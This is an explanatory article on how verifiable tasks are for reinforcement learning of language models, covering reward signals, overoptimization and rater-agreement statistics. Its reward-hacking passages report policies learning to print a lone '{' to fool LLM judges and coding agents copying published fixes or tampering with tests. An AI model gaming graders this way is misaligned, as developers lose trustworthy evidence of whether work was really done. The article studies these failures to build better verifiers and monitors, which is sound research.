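# Measuring how verifiable a task is: agreement, cost and resolution delay

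## What makes a task verifiable, and how training depends on it

A task is verifiable to the extent that a person or a program can tell good answers from bad ones. A spelling test takes seconds to mark. Two editors may never agree on how good a translated poem is, and a prediction about next year's harvest can't be marked until the harvest comes in. Verifiability matters in machine learning because developers improve language models by having them attempt tasks, grading the attempts, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like those that earned high grades. Whatever does the grading is called a verifier. It can be a rule, a suite of software tests, another model or a person.

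The usual measures of verifiability quantify the difference by recording how often raters agree, how far novices' judgements fall short of experts', how much checking an answer costs compared with producing it, and how long it takes for the correct answer to become known. These measures describe the grading, but a developer wants to know what the training will do, which depends on how the grades work as reward.

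### Learning from graded attempts

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that picks actions with certain probabilities. Here the actions are answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic training cycle. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, the verifier gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches. Nobody shows the policy an example answer at this stage, so the reward is the only information about what counts as good, and a wrong grade changes the weights just as a right one does.

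How far the weights move depends on the answer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer and a negative one lowers it. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the baseline comes from the policy's other answers to the same prompt. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

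Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

If a prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the policy might write eight versions, of which two pass their tests and get a reward of 1 and six fail and get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each passing version has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing version has an advantage of −0.58.

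A grader that marks every answer half a point too high does no harm under this formula, because subtracting the mean removes the excess. Errors that affect only some answers in the group can matter a great deal. If all eight versions are wrong but a gap in the tests lets one pass, that version gets an advantage of +2.65, a stronger push than either correct version got in the first case. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert notes that some training recipes filter out such prompts. Others drop the division by the standard deviation, which shrinks the bonus for a lone success but also gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few answers are correct.

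### Where the reward comes from

The simplest verifier is a rule. For a maths problem, a program extracts the final answer from an agreed place in the text and compares it with the key. For the Fibonacci function, it runs the code and checks that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on checks like these, which need no human judgement once written. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, recalls that the method was originally going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. The two names don't mean quite the same thing, because many different correct programs can pass a test suite without being compared with a single true answer.

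When no rule can grade the answers, developers can prompt a language model to grade them, which is called using an LLM judge. They often give the judge a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria to mark one by one. An LLM judge can handle free prose and unusual phrasing, but it can also misread them.

A reward model is a model trained to score answers. People or another AI system compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Training then fits the scores so that the probability of answer a being preferred to answer b is σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a and r_b are their scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding ten to all of them doesn't change any of the probabilities.

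*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) surveys the options for grading coding agents, models that carry out software work over many steps, during training and finds a weakness in each. It describes unit tests as cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. LLM judges are also cheap and capture more of the user's intent, but the model being trained can exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert reviewers understand the intent and resist manipulation, but there are too few of them to grade a training run.

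### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

All of these scores stand in for the quality the developer cares about, so the score that training maximises is called the proxy reward. Researchers keep a more trusted score, the gold reward, out of training and use it to check whether quality rose.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure how a proxy reward diverges from the reward it is meant to approximate. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of various sizes on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose at first. It then fell while the proxy score kept rising, and this later stage is called overoptimization.

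Their fitted curves show the shape. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

with α and β depending on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has gone entirely. For reinforcement learning the curve is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

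Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise in the proxy would not produce the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold reward less than the proxy score (half as much, if the gold reward and the error have equal variance), but the gold reward never turns down as selection gets stronger. The fall they observed requires a different kind of error, or noise with a less ordinary distribution. A measure that reports only how much error a verifier makes therefore can't show whether the gold reward will eventually fall. The gold reward in the experiment was also a model, so the curves show how far the proxy diverged from another model, not from people's judgments.

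How much a policy can gain from optimizing against a proxy depends partly on the data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%, and moving the policy further once K exceeds log M adds nothing.

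Reward hacking is earning a high reward through an error in the grader rather than by doing the task. Some writers use the term interchangeably with overoptimization, but it helps to distinguish reward hacking, a behaviour that a single answer can show, from overoptimization, a stage of training that takes two curves to spot. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, study LLM judges that will mark a lone "{" as the correct solution to a maths problem, so a policy that learns to print "{" is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies the concept to human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards.

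There is some disagreement about whether rule-based checkers belong on that list. Lambert writes that most RLVR setups for maths and code do without a learned reward model because models are robust to overoptimization in those domains. That seems right for a self-contained function or a problem with a numerical answer, but it looks much weaker for an agent with free access to a software repository, where a test suite can be much easier to exploit. The Qwen Team found agents retrieving the published fix for a bug or tampering with the tests. After the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor on the agent's actions, the share of benchmark tasks solved through such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

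### Wei's five properties

The best-known account of what makes a task suitable for this kind of training is AI researcher Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025). Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The essay breaks verifiability into five properties, most of which have a proxy measure.

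| Property | What it requires | Measure that stands for it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Agreement between raters |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Delay: time to check, and time until the truth is known |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Cost of checking |
| Low noise | The verdict tracks quality closely | Error rates: wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected |
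| Continuous reward | One can rank many solutions to the same problem | None |

These measures match the properties only loosely. Raters can agree on a wrong answer, and statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct only for agreement by chance. Cost is a rough guide to scale, since a cheap check may still depend on a handful of people. Wei points out that the properties also depend on preparation. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has the answer key, and code review becomes quick once somebody has written good tests.

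None of the measures captures whether a task's reward is continuous. A verifier could be cheap, instant, undisputed and error-free, and still return only "pass" or "fail". Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples to get a continuous number. That works for a benchmark score but does little for GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt. If all eight attempts at a prompt fail, averaging over other prompts won't show which attempt came closest, whereas partial credit, such as the fraction of tests passed, would. The problem is worst for weak models. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year span. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that a checker would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. With later models, it looked like an ordinary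 task with a measurable trend.

Wei explains the law by arguing that fast, clean grading allows many training steps with a lot of signal in each. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, takes a similar view but lists fewer conditions: it must be possible to start a fresh attempt, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is weaker, since Wei relies mostly on the observation that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. Wei also acknowledges that benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular, which leaves few failures to compare with the successes. Wei's list also omits whether a verifier still works once a policy starts to exploit its mistakes. Low noise is the closest criterion, but a judge can grade ordinary answers almost perfectly and still accept "{" as correct.

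### Four tasks that are easy or hard for different reasons

Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons, though people often divide them only into easy and hard to verify. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares this to splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The easy tasks may have something in common, but the hard ones are whatever is left over. *Benchmarking Real Work* usefully distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check. Four examples show how much further the reasons can differ.

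A Fibonacci function is easy to verify with unit tests. Running them takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, and nobody disputes whether the output matches the expected number. The tests could still miss a bug.

A patient's question about a drug interaction usually has a correct answer, but most people cannot recognize it. A confident wrong answer may look better to a layperson than a careful right one. Physicians can grade the answers, but their time is expensive and they sometimes disagree.

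Many people could grade a short story right away, since it takes only a few minutes to read and no rare expertise to judge. Their grades will differ because their tastes differ, and hiring better readers or waiting longer won't reveal a correct score.

The last example is forecasting the probability that a given bill will become law within six months. Nobody can grade the forecast today, however much they spend, but in six months anyone can do it in seconds with little room for dispute. Even then, one outcome gives little evidence of the forecaster's skill, because a forecast of 80% may have been good even if the bill failed.

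A single "hard to verify" label would obscure that the medical answer, the story and the forecast need different remedies. Money can hire more physicians to check the medical answer, but it can't shorten the six-month wait for the forecast or settle a question of taste about the story. A comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* predicts that AI will take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the other hard ones.

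Separate measures for agreement, expertise, cost and delay would tell these cases apart, but it is less certain that they would also predict the results of training. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against two LLM judges, using the same starting policies for both. Before training, one judge was 97.9% accurate and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the judge that policies exploited more often. A verifiability measure is useful only if it predicts whether training on the signal will make a policy better at the task or better at fooling the grader.

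## Agreement between raters and the ceiling it sets

Lyu and colleagues could measure how accurate their judges were because maths problems have an answer key. There is no key for a medical answer or a short story, so developers ask several people to judge the same answers and measure how often their verdicts match. High agreement suggests that the verdicts depend on the answers and not on who read them. Agreement also limits how well any judge, human or machine, can score when developers test it against those verdicts.

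### Raw agreement, kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

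Suppose two physicians each mark the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| A: unsafe | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Two raters agree on 80 of 100 answers. One labels 58% of the answers "safe" and the other labels 62% "safe". By chance, both would choose "safe" 0.58 × 0.62 = 36% of the time and "unsafe" 0.42 × 0.38 = 16% of the time. Chance agreement (Pₑ) is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58.

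Now suppose nearly all the answers are safe. The physicians both mark 79 as safe and one as unsafe, and they disagree on the other 20 in the same way as before. Raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement has risen to 0.87 × 0.91 + 0.13 × 0.09 = 0.80, and kappa has dropped to −0.02. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the low value does reflect how rarely the physicians agree that an answer is unsafe. Of the 21 answers that at least one of them marked unsafe, they agreed on only one.

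In real datasets, raters can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should act on what it remembers about a user, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Chance alone would have given 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On another check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which makes kappa exactly zero. When agreement is this high and kappa this low, the sample usually has too few exceptions to show whether the raters can recognise one.

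*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a similar case, in which three experts checking annotations agreed 92.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.067. It presents an adjusted kappa of 0.853, which corrects for lopsided labels, as the better measure. With two labels, however, that statistic is 2Pₒ − 1, a rescaling of raw agreement (Pₒ), so it can't show whether the experts would catch the same errors either. A better remedy is to collect more examples of the rare label. If one of the two "raters" is the true answer and both accept the same share of items, kappa equals J, the measure of verifier error that matters for training.

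Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also allow for near misses. On a five-point scale, researchers often count the squared difference, so that a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, treats alpha and kappa as equivalent for two raters with complete data, but they are only close. Alpha pools the two raters' labels when it works out chance, and for the table above it comes to 0.585 against a kappa of 0.584.

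For numerical scores the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater noise)

If differences between essays contribute a variance of 4 to their marks and the graders contribute 5, the ICC is 4/9, or 0.44. In most versions of the ICC, a grader who marks everything one point lower than a colleague adds to the noise. The ICC can therefore understate how useful the scores are for training, since a constant offset cancels out in GRPO as long as the same grader marks the whole group.

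Researchers often label kappa values, calling 0.3 "fair" and 0.5 "moderate", but as James points out, there are no agreed thresholds for these labels.

### The highest score a perfect judge can get

Take a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and two raters who each pick the correct one with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

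P = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2

If the raters agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time (a ≈ 0.84). A perfect judge always picks the correct option, so it matches a rater exactly when that rater is right, which sets the agreement ceiling at 84%. A judge that scores 84% against one person's labels may therefore have no room to improve, and one that scores 73% is about as good as another rater.

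The same reasoning gives the accuracy of a judge that falls short of the ceiling. A judge with accuracy b agrees with a rater with accuracy a at the rate ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, experts comparing two pieces of work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Setting ties aside, those rates imply an accuracy of about 82% for the experts and 75% for the grader, so the gap is five points in agreement but nearly eight in accuracy before rounding.

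The formula assumes that every item is equally hard, and the ceiling can change a lot if that is wrong. Suppose raters are always right on easy items and toss a coin on the rest. Agreement of 73% then means that they toss a coin on 54% of items. A perfect judge matches a single rater on every easy item and on half of the others, which comes to 73%. In intermediate cases, the ceiling against a single rater lies between P and the value the formula gives.

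*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed with one another 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. That is correct if the experts were guessing at random on the hard pairs. If they were instead equally likely to err on every pair, a perfect model would match one expert 83% of the time and the majority of three 92% of the time, so the paper's model would still have plenty of room to improve. Three votes per pair can't show which assumption is right, because the rate of pairwise agreement already fixes how often all three experts will agree. Testing the assumptions would take more votes on each pair, or repeat votes from the same experts.

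Agreement seems to vary a great deal between items in practice. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On a two-way scale, an LLM judge matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did. A single average for this judge would hide how much its score depends on the mix of clear and contested turns.

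### Pooling raters

A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single vote. If raters are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 93% of the time and the majority of five 97%. As the labels become more accurate, a perfect judge's score against them also rises. Pooling doesn't help on items where each rater has a 50% chance of being right, because the majority then has the same 50% chance.

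This explains how a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people deciding which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, while an LLM judge matched their majority 72.0% of the time. The formula gives a ceiling of about 67% for agreement with any one of those people. The judge could score higher because it was predicting the majority's choice.

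For numerical scores, averaging k raters leaves the differences between items alone and divides the raters' noise by k. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the ICC for a single score, the reliability of the average follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Even a perfect model's correlation with that average can't exceed the square root of r_k, except by sampling luck. A realistic starting value for reliability is 0.34, the mean found by a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal peer review. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), a study of reviewing at a machine learning conference, cites this result.

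| Reviewers averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The first few extra reviewers help the most. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 18 of them.

The ceiling for a perfect model is higher than human performance, so a model that matches human raters may still have considerable room to improve. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) measures human performance by the correlation between one rater and the average of the others, and the ceiling by the square root of the pooled ICC.

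One can also run the calculation backwards to estimate how well a judge would do against labels without noise. This is the correction for attenuation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the labels)

A judge that correlates at 0.50 with the average of three reviewers, whose reliability is 0.61, would correlate at about 0.64 with a noise-free average. The full formula also divides by the square root of the judge's own reliability, which is useful for asking whether two concepts are related but overstates the quality of a judge whose noisy scores will be used directly in training. The correction also depends on an accurate reliability estimate. If the same reviewers' reliability were estimated at 0.45, the corrected correlation would be 0.75.

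A ceiling computed from the same labels used to test the model will partly fit the noise in those labels. To avoid this, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's raters into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and tests the model on the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than sampling error, the paper treats this as a sign of leaked labels, an underestimated ceiling or mismatched test conditions, rather than superhuman performance.

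### How often people agree in practice

Several recent datasets allow a comparison of rater agreement across kinds of work. *AttuneBench* (2026) had three people compare replies in emotional conversations. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to work out how often independent reviewers prefer the same paper. *APRES* (2026) cites experiments in which two committees at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, each decided whether to accept the same papers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's medical answer met a criterion. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) had three experts use detailed rubrics to check the spreadsheets, slide decks and reports that AI agents produced for professional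 tasks.

| Question | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument is more persuasive? | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Which reply is better? | *AttuneBench* | 57.6% | 0.14 |
| Which paper is better? | *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* | 61.0% | – |
| Which piece of professional work is better? | *GDPval* | 71% | – |
| Which research report is better? | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4% | 0.43 |
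| Accept or reject this paper? (2021) | *APRES* | 77% | – |
| Does this medical answer meet the criterion? | Borgohain and Mariathas | 77.5% | – |
| Does this professional work meet the criterion? | Singh and colleagues | 99.8% | 1.00 |

How the question is worded seems to matter at least as much as the field. GDPval and MKA both cover professional work, but agreement is 71% in GDPval and 99.8% in MKA. GDPval's experts had to choose between two pieces of work after weighing everything about them. MKA's rubrics split the judgement into an average of 71 checks per task, each stating the value, tolerance or format to look for, which left the experts little to disagree about. The MKA study also limited its checks to the more heavily weighted ones and removed redundant passes so that failures weren't rare, so lopsided labels don't explain the high agreement. An automated grader matched the experts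 on 96.2% of these checks, with a kappa of 0.91.

A rubric does not guarantee high agreement. Physicians using the HealthBench criteria disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they passed 77% of answers overall, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is a little under 0.4. Many of those criteria require a judgement about quality rather than a check of fact. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where people gave partial credit for answers to business cases, only 46.7% of pairs of human scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. For pairs of one automated and one human score, the figure was nearly as high, at 40%.

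Agreement also changes when the same people answer a different question about the same material. AttuneBench's raters agreed 57.6% of the time on which reply was better, but 74.6% of the time on a yes-or-no judgement about the conversations. Agreement also varies somewhat by subject. In the study of research reports, kappa ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast within one task. Two annotators compared pairs of transcripts in which an AI agent had successfully booked a ride, and chose the more efficient one in each pair. They agreed on all 17 pairs in which one agent had sent the user clearly more messages than the other. They agreed on 78.3% of the 23 pairs that differed only in the number of background tool calls, such as checks on travel times. The paper's scoring formula, which penalises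 extra messages and calls, matched one annotator on only 52.2% of those 23 pairs and the other on 60.9%. Noise in the ratings can't easily explain this, since the annotators agreed with each other far more often. The formula only counts the calls and doesn't distinguish useful checks from wasted ones.

Peer review is the best-studied case of experts judging complicated work, and it is only modestly reliable. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 25.9% of decisions in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, chance agreement is 62.5%, so the 77% agreement in 2021 gives a kappa of about 0.39. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a correlation of 0.575 between the two committees' average initial scores in 2021. If each average pooled three or four reviews, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of 0.25 to 0.31 for a single review,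 slightly below the figure for journals. The 61.0% in the table probably understates what two reviewers could achieve if they both read both papers, because the two papers had different reviewers.

Older agreement figures are mainly of historical interest. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a 2023 study of LLM judges in which people agreed with one another, and with the judge, more than 80% of the time. The raters were comparing output from much weaker models, whose faults may have been easier to spot.

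### Why raters disagree

An agreement rate of 70% could come from careless raters, from instructions that raters read differently, or from raters who want different things. Developers can retrain or replace careless raters and rewrite unclear instructions. If raters want different things, neither step will help, and a single reward model will have to favour some people over others.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They add two causes to this list. The item may lack information the rater needs, or the wrong people may be doing the rating, as when AI-written labels stand in for human preferences. They also describe managers who treat all low agreement as error, reject the work and refuse to pay for it. This is unfair, and it doesn't make an ambiguous task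 any clearer.

In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was vague or left out relevant context, against 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was about the same, 13.4%, where the medical question itself was unsettled, so doctors can apparently agree that an answer handles an open question well. Better prompts would reduce disagreement only modestly, though, since vague or missing information explains about 3% of the variation in it. Differences in strictness between physicians don't explain much either, because the physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. Most of the remaining variance is specific to particular combinations of physician, answer and criterion, and the study can't separate a physician's settled view of a case from a passing lapse.

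Training a model on each person's labels is one way to detect stable differences in taste. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people whether an agent picking apples in a small simulated orchard was behaving "respectfully". Kappa was 0.336. Small neural networks trained on one person's labels reached 59% accuracy on average (with both classes weighted equally). A network trained on everyone's labels had 21 times as much data but reached only 48%, no better than guessing. If the labels had differed only through random error, pooling them would have helped. In a second experiment, with nine people and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, kappa was 0.460. The same kind of network reached 79% with individual labels and 77% with pooled ones, so pooling did little harm. The groups were small, but the comparison is useful because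 it tests whether disagreement follows a pattern that a model can learn.

### Asking the same person twice

A more direct test is to have people judge the same item again some days later without seeing their first answer. Careless raters will contradict their own earlier answers as well as other people's, while raters with unusual but settled tastes will disagree only with other people. By comparing how often raters disagree with themselves and with each other, a developer can estimate how much of the disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

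*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran this test on ten people who compared chatbot replies. Three days later, they preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first found one reply much better and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better, so the researchers dropped the slight preferences from their test set. If each person had a fixed preference and reported it with some error, the ceiling formula implies that they reported it correctly 80% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and that much error would agree only 68% of the time, so agreement rates in the high sixties need not reflect any difference in taste.

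Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels used to train reward models don't record a preference. They cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Their evidence comes from two public datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person rated an identical exchange with a chatbot twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

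The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

- They put 25 down to the absence of any real opinion, as with the greeting.
- In 14 the rater seemed to have built a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.
- Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The same rater gave it a 1 on another occasion.
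- One seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

These shares describe only cases the researchers had selected for being inconsistent and sorted by their own reading, so they don't show that most ratings lack an opinion behind them. Inconsistency is less common in a broader set of items, but still substantial. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, scores for pairs of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

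Random noise mattered more here because it didn't cancel out. Raters in the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so a safety label can depend substantially on which raters are kept. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

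Repeat ratings also can't show whether raters disagree because their tastes differ or because they read the instructions differently. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Each will give the same verdicts each time, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. To tell the two apart, a developer has to ask raters what they took the word to mean, or rewrite the instruction and see whether the disagreement goes away.

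Researchers rarely ask the same person to rate the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported repeat ratings. There is also no standard for how long to wait between sessions. After a short gap people may remember their first answer, and after a long one they may have changed their minds. In the HealthBench study, no physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas looked to pathology for a hint of how consistent each physician was. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reach a concordance of 48% on borderline cases, and a pathologist shown the same borderline slide again repeats the diagnosis 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement between pathologists could therefore be noise within each one.

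### Shared errors and hidden answers

Raters can agree because they make the same mistake. The ceiling formula assumes independent errors, and agreement data alone may not show when this assumption fails. If every rater makes the same error on 20% of items and gets the rest right, they will always agree, and the formula will put their accuracy at 100% when it is 80%. Even when errors are independent, the formula has two solutions. Agreement of 73% is equally consistent with raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are right 16% of the time, and only outside evidence can rule out the lower figure. Novices may share errors that experts would catch, so the gap between novices and experts needs to be measured separately.

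Shared errors are a particular concern with LLM judges, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *APRES* reports that committees of LLM reviewers can be much more consistent than human ones, but judges can be consistent and wrong, as two copies of a judge that accepts "{" as a solution would be. In a medical evaluation, a panel of LLMs had an ICC of 0.47 and clinicians had one of 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this small difference to the panel's steadier scoring, not better judgement.

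A narrow rubric can have a similar effect on people. MKA's experts nearly all agreed on whether each listed item was present, and they would have agreed just as much if the list had left out something the client cared about. James warns that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement in this way.

Conversely, raters can disagree about a question that has a definite answer. Two analysts may put the chance of a bill passing at 30% and 80%, and the vote will still settle the question. Referees may split over whether a long proof is correct because the argument is hard to follow. Their kappa would be as low as that of readers arguing about a short story, but if someone writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step.

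## The gap between expert and novice judgement

Two novices can agree on a wrong answer that an expert would reject immediately. The expert–novice gap measures this problem by comparing how well the two groups judge the same answers. Developers can hire almost anyone to grade when the gap is small, but when it is large, a novice's grade may depend more on how convincing an answer sounds than on whether it is right.

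### Measuring the gap with and without an answer key

Where an answer key exists, the gap is the experts' accuracy minus the novices' accuracy. Without a key, one compares how often two experts agree with how often an expert and a novice agree. The two forms are related. Suppose each answer is either acceptable or not, experts judge it correctly with probability a_E and novices with probability a_N, and everyone's errors are independent. Then

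expert–expert agreement − expert–novice agreement = (2a_E − 1)(a_E − a_N)

If experts are right 90% of the time and novices 60%, two experts agree on 82% of answers and an expert and a novice on 58%. The agreement gap is 24 points, smaller than the 30-point accuracy gap. It also shrinks as the experts get worse, so a small gap can mean either that novices are good or that experts are poor. Distinguishing the two requires checking how often the experts agree with each other.

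Three invented tasks show the main patterns. The last two columns give the accuracies that the formula implies.

| Question | Two experts agree | Expert and novice agree | Expert accuracy | Novice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this email state the refund amount? | 96% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Is this advice about two drugs safe? | 82% | 58% | 90% | 60% |
| Should a magazine publish this story? | 58% | 56% | 70% | 65% |

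Both groups agree about the email, so novices can grade it. The experts agree on the drug advice, but the novices don't. Two novices would agree only 52% of the time, and it would take a vote of about 40 of them to match one expert, even if their errors were independent. The experts themselves disagree on the story, so hiring more of them helps little. The accuracies in that row also assume that the story has a correct verdict, which may be false.

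If novices agree with each other far more often than they agree with experts, they share a misconception or a preference, and pooling their votes will only reinforce it.

### GPQA, a test built around the gap

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) so that expertise would make a large difference. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the procedure. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other people who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field tried to answer them, which tested whether a second expert could reach the answers. Highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access also tried, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average.

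The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that they identified in retrospect. The non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. Half an hour of searching evidently didn't make up for the non-experts' lack of training. Because the questions are multiple choice, the test measures whether people can recognise a correct answer, which is close to what a grader does. But a grader usually also reads an argument for the answer, which may be misleading.

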